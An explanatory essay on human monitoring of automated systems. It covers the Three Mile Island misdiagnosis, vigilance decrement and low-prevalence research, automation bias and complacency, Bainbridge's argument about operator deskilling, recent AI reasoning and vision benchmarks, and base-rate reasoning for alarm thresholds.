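The 1951 list counts forming new explanations as inductive reasoning and gives the original idea behind Einstein's theory as its example. Control room crews do this on a smaller scale when an unforeseen fault requires them to think of something that isn't in the manual.

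### Skills, rules and knowledge

Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, described three kinds of behaviour in an influential 1983 article. Skill-based behaviour is practised action that needs little conscious attention, such as keeping a car in its lane. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule from training, a procedure or experience. In knowledge-based behaviour, no stored rule fits the situation, so the person has to reason from an understanding of how the system works, imagine what could be happening and predict what each action would do.

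Rasmussen showed how an operator can read the same flow meter as a signal, a sign or a symbol. An operator who is holding the flow steady adjusts the valve as the needle drifts, without thinking about it. If the valve is shut and the needle does not read zero, the operator follows a rule and recalibrates the meter. If the needle is still off zero after that, the operator has to think about the pipe and may suspect a leak.

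Designers can write procedures and program conventional automation only for the faults they foresee. Neither may work for an unforeseen fault, and the crew must then reason from what they know, which is slow and depends on an accurate mental picture of the plant. An unforeseen fault may also look like a familiar one, in which case the operator applies the familiar rule and has no reason to look for another cause.

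### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the circuit that cools the reactor, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut itself down, all as designed. The valve should have closed seconds later, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

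The relief valve sat on top of the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure in the circuit and contains water with steam above it. Operators used the water level in this tank to judge how full the whole circuit was, because no instrument showed the level in the reactor.

| What the instruments showed | What the crew concluded | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| The relief valve's light was off | The valve had closed | The light showed only that the power holding the valve open was off |
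| The pressuriser's water level was high | The circuit had too much water | Water was leaving through the top of the pressuriser, and steam forming elsewhere pushed more into it |
| Pressure in the circuit was low | They had no good explanation | The circuit was losing water, and what remained began to boil |
| The pipe beyond the relief valve was hot, at up to 285°F (141°C) | It was still warm from the valve's brief opening, and the valve had been leaking anyway | Hot water and steam were pouring through it |

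More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the Three Mile Island accident, and the control room had no way of suppressing the unimportant ones, according to the presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind. Each alarm signalled that one reading had crossed a limit, and the crew had to work out what event the alarms added up to. The gauges for the tank that collected the escaping water might have helped, but they were behind the main panels, where the operators couldn't see them.

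The crew decided that there was too much water. Their training had stressed that the pressuriser must never fill completely, because pressure is hard to control without a cushion of steam. When emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the circuit, the crew cut the flow within minutes. In Rasmussen's terms, they recognised a sign and applied the rule associated with it. The automatic system followed a cruder rule, adding water when the pressure was low, which was the correct response in this case.

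The crew kept to this explanation partly because most of the evidence against it had a harmless explanation. One emergency procedure listed a temperature of 200°F in the outlet pipe as a sign of an open valve, but the pipe had been running hot for weeks. About eight minutes in, the crew also found that valves on the backup feedwater line were wrongly shut, a real fault that may have seemed to account for some of the confusion. The combination of a high level and a low pressure should have stood out, because a circuit with too much water would normally have had a high pressure. Both readings were on display, but the crew had to put them together.

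At 6:22 the crew closed a second valve in the same line, which stopped the leak. Brian Mehler, a shift supervisor who had recently arrived, usually gets the credit, but the testimony is less clear. Edward Frederick, one of the operators, said that an incoming supervisor had suggested it, but also that the crew could think of nothing else to do. By the time they closed the valve, part of the core was above the water, and about half the core eventually melted.

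A newcomer sees the same instruments but hasn't spent two hours explaining away their readings. In 1984 the psychologist David Woods analysed 99 simulated emergencies handled by 23 experienced nuclear crews. The crews caught about half of their mistakes in carrying out a plan but none of their misdiagnoses, which were discovered only when someone from outside stepped in. This is better evidence than a single accident, though a simulator session is much shorter than the night at Three Mile Island.

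Another crew had made the same misdiagnosis eighteen months earlier, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. Those operators also cut the emergency water, but they identified the open valve after about 20 minutes and the reactor was running at low power, so it was not damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer then called for clearer instructions for operators, but these had not reached Three Mile Island by the time of the accident.

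After the accident, US regulators required plants to show the relief valve's actual position and how close the cooling water is to boiling. A computer can instantly calculate that margin from the pressure and temperature. The sensors had supplied both readings in 1979, but people had to realise that operators needed them as one quantity before a machine could apply that concept.

### Finding the rule of an unfamiliar puzzle

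Researchers use the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles devised by François Chollet, to test how well machines form such concepts. Each puzzle has a few pairs of "before" and "after" coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid, then apply it to a new grid.

Solving one puzzle is weak evidence that a solver understands a concept, since it may have found a rule that works only for that puzzle. Arseny Moskvichev and colleagues therefore built ConceptARC, which has ten tasks for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". They reasoned that a solver that succeeds across many variations of a concept probably understands it (*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, 2023).

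People were far better at this in 2023. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) reported that they beat the winning program from an earlier ARC puzzle contest by an average of 40 percentage points per concept. That program scored below 60% on 11 of the 16 concepts. GPT-4, which was not designed for such puzzles, scored below 30% on 15 of them.

Machines have since become good at harder puzzles. In the 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2, a later version of the test, the best entry scored 24%, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the contest. In December 2026 Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and four teams passed 85% (Faisal 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Entries must run offline on limited hardware, so they cannot use the largest commercial models.

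One leading entry shows how a machine can form a concept and check it. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes the system, in which several AI agents separately write and test programs that might turn "before" into "after". Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard.

ARC-AGI-3 is closer to the problem an operator faces when diagnosing an unfamiliar fault. It consists of small games with no stated rules or goal, so a player has to experiment. In March 2026 the leading AI systems scored below 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At its highest effort setting, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The human data came from roughly 500 members of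 the public. The median for each level includes only those who finished it, so people who gave up do not make the human result look worse.

The model scored 99.9% only when it could keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next. When it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, its best score was 62.7%. At a low effort setting, it scored 98.0% with its earlier reasoning and 17.5% with notes alone. Human players remember their previous moves, so the higher figures are the more natural comparison, but an engineer who installs a model without that memory gets much weaker performance. Faisal reports that in December GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with the memory and 70.3% without it, while Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest notes-only score, 81.2%.

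In a separate test where it could run code, GPT-6 Astra wrote small programs for a maze game with guards and moving patrols. One program compared its predictions with what then happened in the game. The crew at Three Mile Island had no comparable way to check whether the temperatures and pressures matched those that a shut valve should produce.

The 1951 entry on inductive reasoning is therefore out of date, but induction is easier in a game than in a power station. ARC Prize says its games are tightly bounded, with deterministic mechanics and fixed goals. Players can also learn by losing, whereas an operator can't open valves at random to see what they do.

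### Simple questions about pictures

A model that can infer the rules of a game may still miscount the coffee mugs in a picture. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of five AI models got it wrong at least once in four tries and at least three out of four people got it right. They then added three close variants of each question, which at least one model had also got wrong. The test has 544 questions in 136 families of four, and 18 models answered each question six times.

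The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on all four tries, which requires 16 correct answers. On this measure, the same five models averaged 86%, and the weakest of the 18 scored 19%.

People were right 90.8% of the time on the original question in each family, but nobody asked them 16 times. If their mistakes were independent, they would get all 16 right only about 21% of the time (0.908¹⁶). On the same assumption, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 right about 61% of the time. The best models do better than that because their failures cluster on particular questions, and people's failures probably do too. The 86% is therefore a reason not to trust a single-try score, but it doesn't show whether people are more consistent than the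 models.

Selecting questions that models had failed also makes the test harder for models, and dropping questions that people had failed raises the human score, which was 80.3% before those questions were removed.

An AI judge attributed 73% of the remaining wrong answers to errors in visual perception, and a second judge attributed 72%. The most common faults were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Overlapping or partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, were a recurring problem. These are largely failures of grouping, and more reasoning did little to reduce them. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its score for getting whole families right rose from 55.1% to 97.5% in mathematics and rule-following, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% in vision.

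People showed the opposite pattern, doing best on vision (84%) and worst on mathematics and rule-following (76%) across all the candidate questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found visual weaknesses that many models share. In an earlier round, all eight models failed the same 16% of its 2,876 items on all three runs. GPT-6 Astra, tested later, ranked first outright in 11 of the benchmark's 21 abilities.

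Some mistakes in *Humanity's First Exam* resemble the one at Three Mile Island. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a riddle instead of the altered version it was given, or accepted a false premise. People made such mistakes too. When asked about a treaty for an event that never happened, three out of four people named a real treaty.

Kelly and colleagues planned sections on analogy and inductive reasoning, but none of those questions passed their quality checks. The exam therefore tests grouping and recognition much better than it tests the ability to form new explanations.

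### Equal accuracy, different groupings

An accuracy score does not show which things an observer groups together. An operator and an automated detector could each classify 240 of 300 sonar contacts correctly but group the contacts differently.

| Contacts | Operator's answers | Detector's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 submarines | 80 submarine, 10 whale, 10 trawler | 60 submarine, 40 trawler |
| 100 whales | 80 whale, 10 submarine, 10 trawler | 80 whale, 20 trawler |
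| 100 trawlers | 80 trawler, 10 submarine, 10 whale | 100 trawler |

Both are 80% accurate. But the detector turns every doubtful contact into a trawler, and so loses 40 submarines to the operator's 20. On the other hand, its answer "submarine" is always right, while the operator's is right only 80 times in 100. (Differences like these can also be useful when the two work as a pair.)

Real networks show a milder version of this pattern. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) compared some 83,000 human answers with those of neural networks on distorted pictures in 16 categories. It looked for lopsided confusions, in which observers mistake A for B more often than B for A. For people, 71% of category pairs were lopsided, by an average of about 4 percentage points. For networks, 54% of pairs were lopsided, by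 an average of 14 points. Three of these networks matched people's accuracy to within statistical error.

People's lopsided confusions may be less widespread than they look, because the measure counts any difference between the two directions, however small, and stray clicks and guesses could create such differences. The networks' stronger lopsidedness is harder to dismiss, and 15 more modern networks were also more lopsided overall than people. Training networks on distorted pictures brought their overall lopsidedness into the human range and raised their accuracy above people's, but their lopsided confusions still covered only 50% to 58% of pairs.

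People and networks may also differ in how abruptly they fail. *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) used confusions to calculate how errors grow as an observer retains less information about a picture. People's errors grew smoothly, while those of most kinds of network changed more abruptly, even when accuracy was equal. Vision transformers, a newer design, did not differ significantly from people in abruptness. A supervisor would presumably get more warning from a detector that fails gradually, though these curves come from a fitted model and nobody has tested them during a real watch.

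In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) studied four networks trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to images. They generated 1,008 pictures, each of which made two of the networks confidently choose different categories. Sixty people then chose between the same two categories. A network used to make a picture predicted a person's choice 49% to 51% of the time, while the majority choice of other people predicted it 85% to 87% of the time.

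The first of those figures is weaker evidence against the networks than it seems. When two networks give opposite answers and a person must pick one of them, exactly one network agrees with the person, so the average has to be about 50%. The result does show that none of the four networks consistently agreed with people. A fairer comparison uses 17 other networks that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Because an image generator made the pictures, there is often no correct answer to whether one shows a lion or a golden retriever, and the networks draw the line between the two in a different place from most people.

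## How well do people watch over automated sensors?

Fitts and colleagues preferred having machines monitor people to having people monitor machines, because people become bored and inattentive when little happens, and sometimes fall asleep. They called monitoring one of the worst jobs for staying alert. They wanted equipment that would make it impossible to break a basic safety rule, such as the rule against assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Railways already worked roughly this way, with people keeping the trains moving and mostly automatic machinery guarding against collisions.

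The group conceded that people do monitor equipment in industry, for example at electrical substations, and it listed its claim as a hypothesis to test. It cited the work of the British psychologist Norman Mackworth as evidence.

### Two hours in front of a clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but the longer they watched, the more submarines they missed. The Royal Air Force asked Mackworth to investigate, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book on workload.

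Mackworth put each observer alone in a cabin, facing a blank dial on which a pointer moved one small step every second. Twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer moved two steps at once, and the observer had to press a key. These double steps made up about 0.7% of all movements. Observers missed about 16% of them in the first half hour of a two-hour watch, 26% in the second and 28% in the last. Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement.

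According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, Mackworth found that a telephone call during the watch, a half-hour break, or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decrement, while urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect.

The pointer behaved the same way in every half hour, so the experiment is good evidence that time on watch itself reduces detection. It is much weaker evidence that people can't monitor, because the observers still caught 72% of the double steps at the end.

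In later experiments, detection usually fell for 20 to 35 minutes before levelling off, and at least half of the drop came in the first 15 minutes. On very demanding tasks, the decline can begin within a few minutes. People also detect fewer signals when the events they must inspect come faster, even if the same proportion of them are signals.

*Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments by Jack Adams and colleagues in which people watched complex displays with 6 to 36 signal sources. Their detection declined little or not at all over several hours, but they missed signals throughout.

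### Lost sensitivity or a stricter criterion?

An operator who reports fewer signals after an hour may have become worse at telling signals from noise (a lower d′) or more reluctant to say yes (a stricter criterion). In 1963 two pairs of researchers reached opposite conclusions about which of these happens. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that the criterion became stricter and d′ stayed the same. Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that d′ fell, even when observers had to choose between alternatives and so could not say yes less often.

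In 1979 Raja Parasuraman argued that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a remembered standard, for example to notice that a tone was slightly louder than usual. In 1995 Judi See and colleagues analysed 138 experimental conditions and found that measured sensitivity declined in most of them, including many that did not meet both of Parasuraman's criteria.

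Those measurements may be misleading, because people on watch raise very few false alarms. Suppose an operator inspects 100 stretches of noise early in the watch and another 100 later on, and raises no false alarms in either period. To get a finite z, a researcher might count half a false alarm in 101, which gives −2.58. If the hit rate falls from 84% to 50%, the calculation is:

- early: d′ = 1.00 − (−2.58) = 3.58
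- late: d′ = 0.00 − (−2.58) = 2.58

The apparent drop of 1 in sensitivity could instead be a stricter criterion. An operator with a constant d′ of 3.5, whose criterion moved from 2.5 to 3.5, would have the same hit rates. That operator would average 0.6 false alarms in the first 100 stretches and 0.02 in the second, so it would be unsurprising to see none in either. David Thomson and colleagues made this objection in 2016. In their experiment, people looked for the names of four-legged animals, and some of the other words named creatures without four legs, which led to more false alarms. When the researchers compared responses to targets and to these similar words, the criterion still became stricter, but the loss of sensitivity disappeared.

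A third possibility is that the operator stops looking for a while. A daydreaming operator produces neither hits nor false alarms, which can resemble a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani varied signal strength to distinguish the three possibilities, since an inattentive person misses even the strongest signals, while a cautious one mainly misses weak ones. McCarley and Yamani found evidence of all three changes. When other researchers applied the method to a larger dataset, lapses of attention explained the apparent loss of sensitivity.

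Of the three explanations for missed signals, a stricter criterion for reporting them has the best evidence. The evidence for lapses of attention is reasonably good, and the evidence for a loss of sensitivity is disputed. A designer needs to know which is causing the misses, because a stronger signal on the display won't help an operator who is looking elsewhere.

### Boredom, exhaustion or good sense

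One explanation for the vigilance decrement is underload, meaning that a dull task lowers arousal. In *The Watching*, Gawron (2019) reports that people with lower physiological arousal detect less, and that caffeine, nicotine, loud noise and the threat of an electric shock all reduce the decrement or improve detection. Caffeine also reduces the decrement in jumping spiders. However, newly trained operators seem to be more aroused than experienced ones, yet they show a larger decrement.

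The opposite explanation is that watching uses up a limited mental resource. Joel Warm, William Dember and Peter Hancock called underload a myth because people describe vigilance tasks as demanding and frustrating. Both theories predict that a break will help, but the resource theory better explains why the decrement is worse when events come faster, since faster events provide more stimulation. It does not easily explain Adams's results with complex displays, where people had far more to watch and their performance hardly declined.

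According to the third explanation, observers sensibly adjust to how rare signals are. Gawron gives the rule for the best criterion. An observer should say "signal" only when the likelihood ratio of the evidence, signal against noise, is at least:

(share of noise ÷ share of signals) × (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

For an operator with a d′ of 2, and leaving aside any value for correct answers, the rule gives these results:

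| Share of signals | Cost of a miss | Best criterion k | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Same as a false alarm | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | Same as a false alarm | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 20 times a false alarm | 1.8 | 58% | 3.6% |

An operator who tried to be right as often as possible would miss 90% of the rare signals. A navy presumably considers a missed submarine far worse than a false alarm, so an adjustment that makes the operator right more often may be wrong for the system.

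Angus Craig analysed 30 published studies in 1978 and found that people typically report too many signals at first, then reduce their reports towards the true number. This could explain much of the decline in detections over time among newcomers, who train on frequent signals and expect them to continue. The adjustment can also go too far, because an observer who misses signals may underestimate how common they are, become more cautious about reporting them and miss more.

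Gawron reports that novices' performance declines less over time if they trained on rare signals, whereas *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people who trained on frequent signals later detect more. Both can be true, since someone who expects many signals starts with a higher hit rate, which then has more room to drop. A designer who wants to find submarines should care about the number of hits rather than the size of the decline.

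Rational adjustment can't be the whole explanation, because a telephone call restored performance even though it gave the observer no information about how often the pointer jumped. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that several causes act together, in proportions that vary with the task. This explanation fits the evidence better than any single cause does.

### Rare targets in visual search

If people adjust to rarity, they should miss rare targets even without a long watch. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested this in 2005 by having volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where "prevalence" means the base rate. Because the experimenters set the base rate, the result is good evidence that rarity causes misses.

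Some of the extra misses happen because a person who has answered "no" hundreds of times in a row presses the key before noticing the target. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that people seldom missed rare targets in a simple search if they could correct their last answer. But in later experiments with X-ray images of luggage, people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. The main cause there seems to be a stricter criterion for reporting a target, since false alarms also fall as targets become rarer.

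Professionals show the effect too. In 2013, Wolfe and colleagues reported tests on 125 newly trained American airport screeners, who searched simulated bags as part of their final evaluation. In the first three blocks, at most 5% of bags contained a threat, and the screeners received no feedback. In the fourth block, half the bags contained a threat, the screeners learned whether each answer was right, and they detected a larger share of the threats. Threats were rare again in a fifth block, but the screeners did better than in the first three.

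The improvement in the fifth block suggests that a burst of frequent targets can keep a searcher's criterion from becoming too strict. But everyone went through the blocks in the same order, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The design also doesn't separate the effect of frequent threats from that of feedback, or show how long the benefit lasts. The participants were new screeners, who had not spent years looking at harmless bags.

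### What reliable automation does to its supervisor

Mackworth's observers looked for the signals themselves, whereas the supervisor of an automated detector usually has other work and needs to look for signals only in case the detector misses one. Complacency means checking an automated system too little because it usually works.

In 1993, Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how well people monitor automation while doing other tasks. Volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while automation monitored the engine gauges, and they had to step in if it missed a fault. The automation's reliability stayed constant for one group and alternated between high and low for another. The first group noticed about a third of the automation's failures and the second about 82%. Volunteers who only had to monitor the gauges noticed nearly all the failures. Complacency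 in this experiment therefore depended on how people divided their attention, and they had little reason to watch automation that seemed to be working.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated verdict instead of examining the evidence oneself. It causes errors of omission, when a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, when a person follows a wrong recommendation. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students flew a simulator with gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was occasionally wrong. When the aid did not report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those with only the gauges. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

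The comparison between groups shows that the aid caused errors of omission. It doesn't show that students were worse off overall with the aid, since that depends on how often an aid is right. The students were also novices in a simulator, where nobody could get hurt.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that a designer who automates because operators are unreliable can make mistakes too. The operator is usually left to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

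Taking over requires manual skill, which deteriorates without use. An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly, with as few actions as possible, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing above and below the target. After monitoring for long enough, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one. The operator also takes over when something has gone wrong and the plant requires unusual actions, which demand more skill than routine control.

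Operators need knowledge of the plant to diagnose a fault. They learn it properly only by seeing the results of their own decisions, and they retain it by using it. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators and that the next generation would never acquire them. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out, but someone supervising an automated plant may have to act within seconds of an alarm.

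Monitoring automated sensors is also difficult. An alarm can detect rare faults, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write down readings doesn't ensure that they notice them. Operators also can't check a fast computer's decisions as it makes them. If the designer installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should prevail when it differs from the computer's.

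Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automation, which rarely needs help, may require the most investment in operator training. This holds if the operator must take over by hand. Where a plant can shut down safely and cheaply, Bainbridge prefers automatic shutdown, which removes much of the problem.

Bainbridge's argument is persuasive, but she reasons mostly from earlier research on skill and memory and doesn't estimate the size of any effect. She also overstates the evidence when she cites Mackworth for the claim that people cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where little happens for more than about half an hour. Mackworth's clock test showed that detection got worse, which is a good reason to add an alarm but doesn't show that sustained attention is impossible.

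### Does more automation make failures worse?

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more within one of the four stages of a task or also took over a later stage. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by automation and by results, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means the result rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means it fell every time.

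| Result | Experiments | Average correlation with automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the system's state | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improved routine work but left people less able to cope when the automation failed. The result for workload narrowly missed statistical significance. The trade-off seemed much stronger in six experiments where automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, with correlations of +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues recommended keeping people involved in choosing actions when they need to be able to take over. But the −0.90 correlation is weak evidence for this, because only two of the six experiments seem to have provided a result for performance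 after a failure.

Since experimenters controlled the degree of automation, the individual studies can support a causal claim about what happens in an experimental session. The summary ranks conditions only by whether they differed significantly, so it can't show how much worse people became. In most of the experiments, the participants were students with little training, who had no long-standing skills to lose.

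Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, argue that this evidence shouldn't guide the design of complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 studies used anyone other than students, and those four show little sign of a trade-off. They also report their own simulator study with licensed nuclear operators, in which automating more of the procedures improved awareness without changing routine performance or workload.

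Their objection is fair, but it leaves open the important question of whether professionals struggle to take over after a breakdown. Of the five studies with military personnel, controllers, pilots or nuclear operators, only one, with air traffic controllers, has a result for manual performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect of automation. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) continued the dispute by testing the trade-off with expert operators in a full-scope simulator. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues accepted that the degree of automation had made no difference there but denied that this was a proper test. ("Lumberjack" refers to tall trees falling harder.) Earlier findings on drivers who supervise partial automation are also mixed, according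 to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025).

### Colonoscopy after months with AI

Short experiments can't show whether professionals lose skill over months, but a 2025 study of colonoscopy comes closer. Doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021 and then used it for some examinations but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

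The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the change and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

This is what Bainbridge would predict, but the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Other things may have changed during those months, such as the doctors' workload or the mix of patients. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for some differences between patients, but they could not adjust for factors nobody recorded. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then have both groups examine patients without it.

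Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost skill. They may have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen and searched less thoroughly without it. A reminder or a change of routine might correct that, while lost skill would require practice. The detection rate would fall in either case, so it can't be used to tell which one happened.

### What helps a monitor

Breaks are the best-supported way to maintain vigilance. Besides Mackworth's half-hour rests, *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in detection and the slowing of responses.

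Stronger and longer signals are also easier to detect. Detection improves with duration up to about four seconds, and in one experiment, making the sounds louder halfway through the watch improved detection for the rest of it. *Vigilance and Target Detection* recommends presenting a signal both audibly and visually, which worked better than either alone in vigilance experiments. However, the sonar operators whom Kobus and colleagues tested did no better with both than with the better of the two, so a designer should test the combination on the actual task. Several hundred practice trials can make detection automatic enough to avoid the decrement in simple tasks.

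Feedback is harder to provide outside the laboratory, because nobody can tell an operator about a submarine that everyone missed. Airports work around this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags and telling the screener afterwards. Gawron warns that artificial signals can act like false alarms and that irrelevant signals can greatly slow the response to real ones. Bainbridge opposes staging extra computer failures because operators would stop trusting the computer. Adding a second person on watch does not guarantee detection, since pilots and controllers have both overlooked aircraft that later collided.

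To counter complacency, training can include failures of the automation. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, people who met wrong diagnoses during practice checked the system's later diagnoses more thoroughly. Bainbridge suggested a period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, simulator practice. This follows from the argument about lost skill, but Bainbridge presented no trial of it.

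Researchers seldom recommend avoiding the monitoring job, which was the 1951 solution. Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, sorted the advice in influential studies of automation from several industries. About 70% or more of the studies suggested supporting the supervisor's thinking or making better use of the surroundings, and about half suggested training and incentives or less time spent supervising. Fewer than 5% suggested removing the role. What researchers recommend may differ from what works.

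Carmakers have partly adopted the other half of the 1951 advice, which was to have machines monitor people. In a Tesla of about 2017, a driver who ignored the first warning to hold the wheel heard beeps 15 seconds later. After 30 seconds, the car began to slow down and turned off automatic steering for the rest of the trip. Of the seven manufacturers that Cabrall and colleagues compared, only General Motors used a camera to check whether the driver was paying attention. Most of the others relied on steering or contact with the wheel, but a driver can hold the wheel while thinking about something else.

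## How should a person use the verdict of an automated detector?

In principle, an operator should treat an automated detector's alarm as one more piece of evidence, and weigh it according to how accurate the detector is and how rare the signals are. In experiments, people tend to give good detectors too little weight and poor ones too much, so a person using a good detector can easily do worse than the detector alone.

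### Where to set the alarm

*Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) analyses an arrangement common to cockpits, automated factories and power-station control rooms. A machine watches the process and alerts the operator when something looks abnormal. The operator, whom Sorkin and Woods call an alerted monitor, examines the data, confirms or rejects the alert, and acts. The analysis showed that the alarm threshold designers usually choose, which gives the machine alone the best balance of hits and false alarms, is not the best one for the machine and operator together.

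An operator who looks only when the alarm sounds can reject a false alarm but can't catch a signal the detector missed. Suppose a detector and an operator each have a d′ of 2 and make independent errors. Of 100,000 sonar contacts, 1,000 are submarines, and missing a submarine is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If the detector worked alone, its best criterion would be 1.8. The table compares that setting with a more lenient one, and assumes that the operator judges the alarms as well as possible in both cases.

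| Arrangement | Alarms to check | Submarines missed | False reports | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone, criterion 1.8 | – | 421 | 3,557 | 12,000 |
| Detector and operator, criterion 1.8 | 4,100 | 453 | 1,213 | 10,300 |
| Detector and operator, criterion 1.0 | 16,500 | 285 | 2,625 | 8,300 |

At the setting that is best for the detector alone, the operator removes about two-thirds of the false reports but also rejects 32 real submarines. The laxer setting is close to the best for the detector and operator together, but it produces four times as many alarms to check. At a minute each, checking them would take the operator about 276 hours instead of 69, and a hurried operator would not judge them as well as assumed in the table.

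A strict alarm threshold may therefore be best when the operator is busy. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, cite Sorkin and Woods as showing that a person and a detector together may outperform the person alone only when the detector's false-alarm rate is fairly low. Sorkin and Woods expected large gains from matching the threshold to the operator's workload. They based this on a mathematical model, so a designer would still have to measure how well operators check alarms when there are many.

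### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose a detector catches 95% of signals and raises a false alarm on 5% of noise, which is a d′ of about 3.3. One case in 1,000 contains a signal. In 100,000 cases there are 100 signals, and the detector finds 95 of them. There are also 99,900 cases of noise, and 5% of those produce 4,995 false alarms. The share of alarms that are true is:

95 ÷ (95 + 4,995) = 1.9%

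The rule that Edwards used for intelligence reports gives the same answer. An alarm is 95 ÷ 5 = 19 times as likely with a signal as without one, so it raises the odds of a signal from 1:999 to 19:999. The alarm is strong evidence, but a signal was so unlikely beforehand that it remains unlikely. Someone who hears that a detector is "95% accurate" and concludes that an alarm is 95% likely to be correct has ignored the base rate.

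Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, point out that even when a very sensitive detector has a very strict threshold, only a small proportion of its warnings may be true. If a stricter threshold lowered the false-alarm rate of the detector above from 5% to 0.1%, 37% of its alarms would be true, but it would find only 58% of the signals.

The detector is much more reliable, however, when it stays silent. At the original setting it stays silent in 94,910 cases and is wrong in 5 of them, or about one in 19,000. An operator is right to doubt every alarm and not to worry when there is none.

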